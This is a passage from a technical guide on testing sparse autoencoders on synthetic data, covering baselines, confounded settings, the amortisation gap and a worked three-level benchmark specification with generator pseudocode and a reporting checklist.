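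A linear probe does not set an absolute ceiling, because a nonlinear reader can recover strengths that no linear reader can, as the example of two opposite features showed. Shi and colleagues add that a linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to work for every combination of them, while sparse optimization needs a roughly linear width. Probes also become unreliable for rare features. A feature that fires with probability 0.0005 would appear about 700 times in the 1.4 million samples left for fitting, which is fewer than the 768 weights in each probe.

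Sparse coding with the true dictionary provides a nonlinear reference. For each activation x, it finds the non-negative coefficients a that minimise

½‖x − Fa‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where the columns of F are the planted directions. ConSDL solves the same problem with its learned directions, using an algorithm called FISTA. It starts with all coefficients at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error, subtracts a small constant and sets negative values to zero. Momentum from earlier steps speeds it up. The designer can then refit the non-zero coefficients, as ConSDL does.

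In the earlier example with three features in a plane, features 1 and 2 fired at strengths 2 and 1, but the plain dot products gave 1.5 and 0. With λ = 0.1, sparse coding gives 1.8 and 0.8, and refitting restores 2 and 1.

If sparse coding fails at every reasonable λ, the coefficients are hard to determine even with the right directions, and the designer should lower k or raise D. If it succeeds, the SAE's problem is in its encoder or in learning the dictionary. ConSDL's success in the tests by Choi and colleagues is even stronger evidence that the difficulty comes from the SAE, because ConSDL had to learn the dictionary as well.

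### Methods that should fail

The cosine that random directions would give is the lowest worth reporting. Its expected value comes from the earlier formula for a feature's nearest neighbour, with the SAE's L latents replacing the N − 1 other features. The table compares these expected values with measured ones. For MAIS-O43, both columns use signed cosines.

| Test | Best cosine expected by chance | Measured |
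|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, 4,096 latents | about 0.15 after one-to-one matching | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| ConSDL tests, TopK with 12,288 latents | about 0.14 | 0.18 |
| MAIS-O43, 256 latents | about 0.35 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| MAIS-O43, 512 latents | about 0.37 | 0.71 |

A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance in SynthSAEBench but only moderately above it in MAIS-O43. The last two rows also help in judging wider SAEs. At the same penalty and nesting, doubling the latents in MAIS-O43 raised the measured cosine from 0.57 to 0.71 but raised the chance value by only about 0.02, so chance matches explain little of the improvement.

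Scores that depend on latents firing need a baseline from a random SAE with the same L0 as the trained one. Chanin built one for Gemma-2-2b by randomising the weights and adjusting the threshold. The random SAE scored 0.744 on a benchmark that classifies text from a few latents, and the trained SAE scored 0.858. A new SAE that scored 0.80 would be only about halfway between them.

The control with shuffled decoder directions shows which part of an SAE a score measures. In the same benchmark, the shuffled SAE scored 0.857, almost the same as the original, so the benchmark measures only the encoder. On synthetic data, shuffling should bring F1 close to zero. If F1 stays high, the scoring code is probably wrong.

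### Five SAE designs on the same data

Comparing several SAE designs on one generator also helps, because differences between them can't come from the data alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on SynthSAEBench at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each value.

| Design | Recovery (MCC and F1) | Explained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | highest overall | low | many at an L0 of 15 |
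| BatchTopK | intermediate | intermediate | some at an L0 of 15 |
| JumpReLU | close to BatchTopK | close to BatchTopK | few |
| Matching Pursuit | low | highest | none |
| L1 | low | low | none with a gradual increase of the penalty |

The Matryoshka SAE's scores fell at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents rather than to the design itself. Modifying the loss to reactivate latents reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A designer who doesn't count dead latents might wrongly conclude that Matryoshka SAEs can't represent sparse data.

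The Matryoshka SAE may also have had an advantage because its smallest nested portion has 128 latents, and the benchmark has 128 trees whose roots are the 128 most frequent features. The test with a deeper hierarchy also used 128 trees, so it doesn't rule this out. Changing either number would show whether the match matters.

### Separating encoder error from dictionary error

An SAE can learn the right directions and still compute poor coefficients, because its encoder computes them in a single pass. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. According to Choi and colleagues, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) showed that optimising the coefficients directly, with the dictionary fixed, substantially improves recovery.

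Choi and colleagues measured the gap in the test described earlier by freezing each learned dictionary and running 50 FISTA steps per sample to search for better coefficients. The table shows their results for features with equal firing probabilities. Coefficient correlation is the correlation across samples between each latent's values and the true coefficients of its matched feature, averaged over all pairs.

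| SAE | N | Mean cosine of directions | Coefficient correlation, encoder | Coefficient correlation, sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
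| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 3,072 features, the ReLU SAE falls 0.17 short of a perfect correlation. Sparse coding reduces this gap to about 0.03, so the SAE's encoder caused most of the error. With 9,216 features, sparse coding doesn't help the TopK SAE at all, because its dictionary contains almost none of the right directions.

The number of active latents (L0) should stay the same in this comparison. For the ReLU SAE with 9,216 features, L0 rose from 63 to 93 during sparse coding, so part of the improvement may come from more latents being active. The TopK results don't have this problem, since Choi and colleagues kept L0 at 60.

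A designer can also divide the encoder's error into choosing the wrong latents and giving them the wrong values. Refitting only the latents that the encoder activated corrects their values, while a full search can also activate others. In the three-feature example, a plain reading misses feature 2, and refitting feature 1 alone still gives 1.5, so the error comes from the missing feature.

This test examines only the finished SAE, so it can't show why the dictionary is wrong. The decoder learned from the encoder's coefficients throughout training, so a poor encoder may have caused the poor dictionary. ConSDL's success supports this explanation, but ConSDL also adds refitting and a penalty on similar directions. Choi and colleagues report that Pacela, Joshi and colleagues also replaced the encoder with sparse coding during training in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), but found worse recovery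 with larger dictionaries. Removing the encoder may therefore not be enough.

### SAE width and the number of features

SynthSAEBench deliberately uses SAEs with fewer latents than features, as in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that narrow SAEs tend to mix several features in one latent, and that the benchmark is meant to find designs that avoid this. An SAE with 16,384 latents would not face the same problem.

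The argument for equal width is that a narrow SAE can get a low score for minimising its training loss correctly. Consider a parent feature with four children, exactly one of which fires whenever the parent does. All strengths are equal and all directions perpendicular. If the SAE has only one latent for the family, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is

f_parent + ¼(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)

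scaled to length 1. Its cosine with the parent is 0.89, so even perfect training would not recover the parent's direction exactly.

By a rough calculation, this kind of mixing would account for only a small part of the Matryoshka SAE's error in SynthSAEBench. If the 4,096 latents cover the highest-ranked features, about 1,700 features at the third level of the trees have latents while none of their children do. When one of these parents fires, one of its children almost always fires too. If the latents for these 1,700 parents have a cosine of 0.89 with their features and all other latents match perfectly, the MCC is 0.96. The Matryoshka SAE reached 0.79 at an L0 of 25. The calculation omits other kinds of mixing that a limited L0 could encourage.

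Narrow SAEs make sense for ranking designs that researchers will use on language models. Equal width is better for finding which property of the data causes a failure, because it removes the shortage of latents. Choi and colleagues use equal width throughout, and MAIS-O43 includes it.

The most informative test is to train SAEs of several widths, such as 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, on the same data and score them all on the same 4,096 frequent features. The usual MCC is unsuitable because a wider SAE has more matched pairs, so the average includes rarer features. If recovery of the frequent features hardly changes with width, a shortage of latents was not the main problem. Additional latents can also split a feature among themselves. In MAIS-O43, this happened in 5 of 20 SAEs with 512 latents for 256 features.

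### The L0 to compare at

A narrow SAE also needs a lower L0 than the data. In SynthSAEBench, the oracle has an L0 of about 25, although 34 features are active on average. An SAE that must activate 34 latents has to use some incorrectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most designs.

Even then, the best L0 differs between F1 and MCC. Chanin compared the five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every design except Matryoshka, where it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently or levelled off. Extra activations create false positives, which lower F1, but they don't necessarily move the decoder directions.

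To compare two generators, the designer should therefore train sparse autoencoders at several L0 values on each and compare the whole curves. If k differs between the generators, the designer should scale the range of L0 values in proportion to k.

### Confounding in the MAIS-O43 experiment

MAIS-O43 was meant to show how nesting affects recovery. Its generator groups 256 features into 128 pairs and nests a share γ of the pairs. A nested child fires only if its parent fires and its own random draw, with probability 1/32, succeeds. So it fires with probability 1/1,024, compared with 1/32 for every other feature. In theory, the best sparse solution for two nested features merges them by giving one latent the parent's direction and another the sum of both directions.

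The full plan has 165 combinations of γ, L1 penalty and SAE width, with 20 SAEs for each. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs exactly as specified, covering ten of these combinations, and none recovered the dictionary. Another 3,300, trained with a faster optimizer that uses small batches, covered the whole plan and also failed. None of the SAEs merged two features by the study's definition. A third of the 3,300 had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features.

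With the strongest penalty and 256 latents, the results for different amounts of nesting show how easy this experiment is to misread. The firing probabilities determine the true k.

| γ | True k | Share of latents active | Density relative to the true features | Median best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 47.9% | 15.3 times | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 47.9% | 16.9 times | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 47.6% | 20.1 times | 0.58 |
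| 0.8 | 4.9 | 46.7% | 24.3 times | 0.54 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 45.0% | 27.9 times | 0.47 |

The SAEs used slightly fewer latents as γ increased. Their relative density rose because the true number of active features fell by half, which makes the SAEs look much less sparse under nesting.

The cosines have a similar problem. Each nested child fires about 256 times in the 262,144 training samples, while other features fire about 8,192 times. With γ = 1, half of all features are rare children, so the lower median could result from rarity, nesting or both. Separate scores for parents and children would show which features became harder to recover, but the designer would also need a control in which the children fire independently with probability 1/1,024. Both data sets would then have the same firing probabilities and the same k, and would differ only in which features fire together.

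The SAEs also failed without any nesting. At this penalty and γ = 0, no feature reached a cosine of 0.90 with any latent. We can't learn much about how nesting harms recovery from an experiment where recovery fails even without it.

Plascencia reports that the learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones across all ten combinations. The lowest figure is for the SAEs with 512 latents, and it compares the proportion of latents active with the proportion of true features active. By count, these SAEs activated about 120 latents for 6 true features, or 20 times as many. The study counts any value above 0.00000001 as active, so some of the excess may be tiny values. Counting only values above, say, 1% of the average feature strength would show how much.

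The experiment shows that an L1 SAE can fail on this data even without nesting. The optimizer is an unlikely cause, since small batches gave almost the same result at the best-performing setting with 256 latents. Plascencia also checked the code with 49 automated tests, which makes a programming error less likely.

But the experiment can't show that the data are too hard, because it has no estimate of the best achievable result. Sparse coding with the true dictionary would be a first test that needs little compute. The results also cover only one SAE design and one random dictionary. The 20 SAEs for each combination share the same training data, so their agreement shows only that the starting weights made little difference. Plascencia lists exact sparse coding, other designs, new dictionaries and controls with matched frequencies as next steps.

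### Settings that change together

Even a setting with a clear name can change more or less than a designer expects. SynthSAEBench creates correlations by giving each feature a normally distributed number and letting the feature fire if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends only on the feature's firing probability, so correlating the numbers leaves that probability unchanged, at least before the hierarchy takes effect. Two settings, a scale s and a rank r, control the correlations. By the published formula, the typical correlation between two features' numbers is

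s²√r

The standard scale of 0.1 and rank of 25 give a correlation strength of only 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank from 1 to 100 at a scale of 0.075 and found almost no effect. They describe the rank as changing the pattern of correlations but not their strength. The formula implies that the strength rose tenfold, from about 0.006 to 0.056, but the correlations were weak throughout.

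They also varied the scale from 0 to 0.25. Explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. However, the published procedure shrinks all correlations when any feature's values would exceed a limit. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, this should happen above a scale of about 0.13. Scales in the upper half of the range would then all produce nearly the same correlations, typically about 0.08. The small effects in these tests therefore don't show that SAEs can handle strong correlations. Measuring how often pairs of features fire together in the generated samples would reveal both problems.

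The next table lists the main settings that change together and how to separate them.

| Setting the designer changes | What else changes | What to hold fixed or compare |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | k, if the generator clips probabilities at 1, and the number of rare firings | Rescale the probabilities to keep k fixed, and use enough samples for the rarest feature |
| Number of features, N | Firings per feature | Keep k fixed and increase the number of samples in proportion to N |
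| Number of dimensions, D | Interference and the number of SAE weights | Keep k fixed and check at every D that longer training doesn't improve the scores |
| Spread of strengths | Mean squared strength, and therefore interference, and the share of zero strengths | Keep the mean squared strength fixed and use a distribution without zeros |
| Hierarchy or nesting | Firing probabilities of the children, and k | Compare with independent features that have the same measured firing probabilities |
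| Correlation rank | Correlation strength | Keep s²√r fixed and measure how often features fire together |
| SAE width | The number of features that can have their own latent, and the pairs included in MCC | Score the same list of features at every width |
| True k | Interference and the most suitable L0 | Keep k/D fixed to isolate sparsity, and compare several L0 values at each k |

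## A worked specification with three levels of difficulty

A designer can use a small benchmark to test whether an SAE fails because features are rare or because they overlap. Level 1 below is meant to be solvable, level 2 changes only how often features fire, and level 3 changes only the number of dimensions. The benchmark is an illustration. Its numbers come from the formulas derived earlier, and no one has published SAE results for these settings.

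### The generator

All three levels have N = 2,048 features, of which k = 10 are active on average. Directions are random, features fire independently, and strengths are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. There is no noise or offset.

```
N, k = 2048, 10

def make_level(D, beta, seed):
    rng = random_generator(seed)
    F = rng.normal(size=(N, D))
    F = F / length_of_each_row(F)        # random directions of length 1
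    w = 1 / arange(1, N + 1) ** beta     # beta = 0 gives equal weights
    p = k * w / sum(w)                   # probabilities that sum to k
    assert max(p) < 1
    return F, p

def sample(F, p, n, rng):
    fires = rng.uniform(0, 1, size=(n, N)) < p
    strength = rng.uniform(1, 2, size=(n, N))
    a = fires * strength                 # true coefficients
    return a @ F, a                      # activations and labels

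level_1 = make_level(D=256, beta=0,   seed=1)
level_2 = make_level(D=256, beta=0.5, seed=1)
level_3 = make_level(D=64,  beta=0,   seed=1)
```

Levels 1 and 2 share a seed, so they have identical directions. Level 3 needs new ones because its space has fewer dimensions. The code doesn't push the directions apart because that would help the levels unequally, lowering the typical cosine by up to 6% in 256 dimensions but by less than 2% in 64.

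SAELens, the library behind SynthSAEBench, can build the same data. It has no built-in uniform distribution for firing strengths, but it accepts custom functions that modify the coefficients. A designer can set every feature's firing strength to 1 and multiply each coefficient by a number drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. Decode Research describes these tools as a beta version and advises users who need stability to pin the library version.

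The formulas give these values:

| Quantity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, D | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Expansion ratio, N/D | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Firing probability | 0.0049 | 0.112 to 0.0025 | 0.0049 |
| Interference if all strengths are 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Interference for strengths from 1 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Compressed-sensing yardstick, in dimensions | 119 | 119 | 119 |
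| Firings of the rarest feature in 10 million samples | 48,800 | 24,800 | 48,800 |
| Best signed cosine expected from 2,048 random latents | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Before training, the designer should check these values on 100,000 generated samples. The average number of active features should be very close to 10, and the mean squared length of the activations should be about 23.3. For a typical feature, the standard deviation of fᵢ·x − aᵢ should be about 0.30 in levels 1 and 2, and 0.60 in level 3.

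### Level 1: a test that should be solvable

For coefficients of 1, the interference is √(10/256) = 0.198. Strengths between 1 and 2 have a mean square of 7/3, which raises it to

√(10 × 7/3 / 256) = 0.302

The average firing has a strength of 1.5, five times that of the interference, and the weakest is still more than three times as strong as the interference. If the interference is roughly normal, a detector that applies a threshold to plain dot products, set to allow one false positive per sample, finds about 88% of firings.

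The mean maximum cosine comes from the exact distribution for random directions, which gives 0.224.

The yardstick is 2 × 10 × ln(2,048/10) + 1.25 × 10 = 119 dimensions, less than half of the 256 available. The number of active features varies between samples, but by the same formula even 25 would fit within 256 dimensions. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have more than 25 active features.

Published results also suggest that level 1 is solvable. In the smallest test by Choi and colleagues, ReLU and TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine of 0.98, even though that test had more features, more interference and a yardstick closer to the available dimensions than level 1 does. An SAE that fails at level 1 therefore probably has a problem with its design or training.

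### Level 2: unequal frequencies

Level 2 replaces the constant probability with pᵢ = C/√i. The sum of 1/√i over 2,048 features is 89.06, so C, the probability of the most frequent feature, is 10/89.06 = 0.112. The rarest feature fires with probability 0.112/√2048 = 0.0025, or about 24,800 times in 10 million samples.

The directions and k do not change, and the interference stays almost the same. About 529 features fire more often than in level 1, and the other 1,519 fire less often. Even the rarest feature still fires half as often as in level 1, so this level mainly tests whether an SAE favours frequent features, not how little data it needs. If we knew which samples contained the rarest feature, averaging them and subtracting the overall mean would give a vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's direction is above 0.999.

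A steeper law would be a harder test, but an exponent of 1 can't give k = 10 unless the probabilities are capped. The sum of 1/i over 2,048 features is about 8.2, so the most frequent feature would need a probability of 10/8.2 = 1.22. Without a cap, the exponent can't exceed about 0.95. With an exponent of 1 and a cap of 0.4, the three most frequent features fire with probability 0.4, the others follow 1.38/i, and k is 10 again. The rarest feature then fires about 6,700 times in 10 million samples.

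For level 2, the designer should report scores in frequency bands. Bands of equal size would be uninformative, because the probabilities in the rarest three quarters of the features differ by only a factor of two. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the rank halves the probability, so these bands work better:

| Ranks | Features | Lowest probability | Share of all firings | Firings of the rarest feature in 10 million samples |
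|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 8 | 0.040 | 5% | 397,000 |
| 9 to 32 | 24 | 0.020 | 6% | 198,000 |
| 33 to 128 | 96 | 0.0099 | 13% | 99,000 |
| 129 to 512 | 384 | 0.0050 | 25% | 49,600 |
| 513 to 2,048 | 1,536 | 0.0025 | 51% | 24,800 |

The first band has only eight features, so one missed feature lowers its recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points. A designer should pool results for this band over several dictionaries.

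### Level 3: fewer dimensions

Level 3 returns to equal frequencies and reduces D from 256 to 64, which doubles the interference. The plain reader from level 1 now finds only about 23% of firings at one false report per sample. The yardstick is still 119 dimensions, almost twice the 64 available. By this formula, 64 dimensions are enough only for samples with four or fewer active features, about 3% of the data.

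But the yardstick is deliberately cautious. It is a simple upper bound on the smallest value, over all τ, of

k(1 + τ²) + (N − k) E[max(0, |g| − τ)²]

where g is a standard normal draw. Solving this numerically gives 71 dimensions instead of 119. If coefficients cannot be negative, g replaces |g| and the result is 62. With 11 active features it is already 66. Non-negative sparse coding with the true directions should therefore recover roughly half of the samples in 64 dimensions, mostly those with ten or fewer active features. The designer should measure this directly and compare the SAE with the result.

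Learning the directions could be easier than reading individual samples. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK recovered 99.9% of equally frequent features at the same expansion ratio of 32, with slightly more interference. Not every design is therefore certain to fail at level 3.

Lowering D increases interference, but it also brings the nearest features closer together and leaves the SAE with a quarter as many weights. An extra run with D = 256 and k = 40 helps separate these effects, because it has the same interference as level 3 but keeps the mean maximum cosine at 0.22. Non-negative sparse coding should still work, since it needs about 176 of the 256 dimensions. If an SAE with a target L0 of 40 fails here too, strong interference is enough to explain the failure. If it succeeds, the failure in level 3 is probably due to the smaller space.

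### Training the SAEs

The SAEs should have 2,048 latents, one for each feature. A narrower SAE would make levels 1 and 2 hard to compare. An SAE with 512 latents could cover at most 25% of firings in level 1 but 49% in level 2, so level 2 could look easier for reasons unrelated to learning.

The target L0 should be 10, with further runs at 7, 14 and 20. In level 3, L0 should not go much higher, because Shi and colleagues note that TopK solutions become dense and resemble principal components as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

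The activations should keep their original scale. Rescaling them to a length of √D would give an average strength of 5.0 in level 1 but 2.5 in level 3. The same L1 penalty or JumpReLU threshold would then have different effects in the two levels.

Training on 10 million fresh samples in batches of 256 gives about 39,000 updates, roughly as many as in the tests by Choi and colleagues. This may be too few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scale the number of samples with the number of SAE weights to the power 0.6. Their rule gives about 68 million samples for level 1, scaled from their standard 200 million. The designer should repeat the runs with 40 million samples and keep increasing the number while the scores improve. Level 3 should have as many samples as level 1, even though its SAEs are smaller.

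*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test of small trained toy models with 20 features in 20 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own. When features were inactive in 99% of samples, about 82% of them still appeared to share dimensions, which the paper attributes to under-training. Features in level 1 are even rarer, so the benchmark needs a similar control that gives the same 2,048 features perpendicular directions in 2,048 dimensions. This removes all interference but keeps k and the firing probabilities. An SAE that fails on this control needs more training or has a bug.

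Three dictionaries and three SAE seeds per dictionary give nine runs for each level and L0. With three levels and four L0 values, each SAE design needs 108 runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard run takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU for about 195,000 updates. At a similar speed, each run here would take about four minutes at most, and all 108 would take about seven hours.

Testing on different dictionaries matters because results may vary very little across SAE seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench reports a standard deviation in MCC of at most 0.003 across seeds at an L0 of 25, but all of those SAEs were trained on data from the same dictionary.

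### The references to include

The most important comparison is with sparse coding that uses the true dictionary, especially at level 3. An oracle that returns the true feature activations tests the scoring code, and supervised probes show how well a linear readout can do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* proposes another useful baseline, an SAE whose decoder directions stay frozen at their random initial values while the rest trains normally. This baseline's explained variance shows how well an SAE can reconstruct the data without learning decoder directions. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance at an L0 of 160, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

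The paper also proposes a softer version, in which each direction may move as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a latent can almost never reach a given feature under this limit. The limit is less restrictive in this benchmark, which uses fewer dimensions. A latent that starts at the best chance cosine with its nearest feature could raise that cosine to about 0.75 in 256 dimensions and about 0.88 in 64. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the safer baseline here.

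### What different patterns of scores would mean

The next table gives the most likely reading of each pattern. Cosines are signed and come from one-to-one matching.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosines in both level 1 and the perpendicular control | Too little training or a programming error | Score the oracle, then train for longer |
| Good control, low cosines in level 1, L0 far above 10 | Sparsity penalty too weak | Increase the penalty until L0 is near 10 |
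| High cosines but low F1 in level 1 | Encoder error or a poor cut-off | Tune each latent's cut-off and try sparse coding with the learned dictionary |
| In level 2, only the rarer bands score worse than in level 1 | Rarity | Train on four times as many samples |
| In level 2, all bands score worse by a similar amount | Probably not rarity alone | Check the measured k and compare several L0 values |
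| In level 3, high cosines but low F1 for both the SAE and true-dictionary sparse coding | Too few dimensions to read individual samples | Repeat with D = 128, where the yardstick of 119 fits |
| In level 3, high F1 for true-dictionary sparse coding but not for the SAE | A limitation of the SAE | Test the encoder and the learned dictionary separately |
| In level 3, cosines near 0.42 with high explained variance | The SAE reconstructs the data from wrong directions | Compare with the frozen decoder and check L0 |

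If longer training doesn't improve the rare bands in level 2, the training objective probably favours frequent features.

Level 2 can show the harm from unequal frequencies only if the SAE succeeds at level 1. An SAE that fails at level 1 may do better at level 2 than at level 1, as TopK did with the larger dictionaries that Choi and colleagues tested.

A designer who compares raw cosines between levels 1 and 3 would underestimate the damage, because the chance value is twice as high in level 3.

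### Reporting checklist

Other researchers need the following information to repeat the test. The right-hand column gives the values for this example.

| Item | Values to report |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | N = 2,048; D = 256 or 64; random directions without optimization; measured mean maximum cosine |
| Frequencies | Equal, or a power law with exponent 0.5 and no cap; independent firing; k = 10; highest and lowest probability, both planned and measured |
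| Strengths, noise and offset | Uniform from 1 to 2; none; none |
| Preprocessing | No centring or rescaling |
| Samples | 10 and 40 million, all fresh; batch size 256; number of updates; firings of the rarest feature |
| SAE | Design; 2,048 latents; target L0 of 7, 10, 14 and 20; measured L0; number of dead latents and the rule for counting them |
| Training | Optimizer, learning rate, penalties, any loss for reviving latents, and which data the designer used to tune them |
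| Seeds | Three dictionaries and three SAE seeds for each; the spread across both |
| Scores | Signed cosines after one-to-one matching; F1 with its cut-off; explained variance; the list of features in each average |
| Evaluation data | 500,000 new samples, in which the rarest feature of level 2 fires about 1,240 times |
| References | Oracle, probes, sparse coding with the true dictionary, random latents, frozen decoder and the perpendicular control |
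| Frequency bands | Ranks 1–8, 9–32, 33–128, 129–512 and 513–2,048, each with its own cosine and F1 |
| Files | Generator code, library version, saved directions and firing probabilities |
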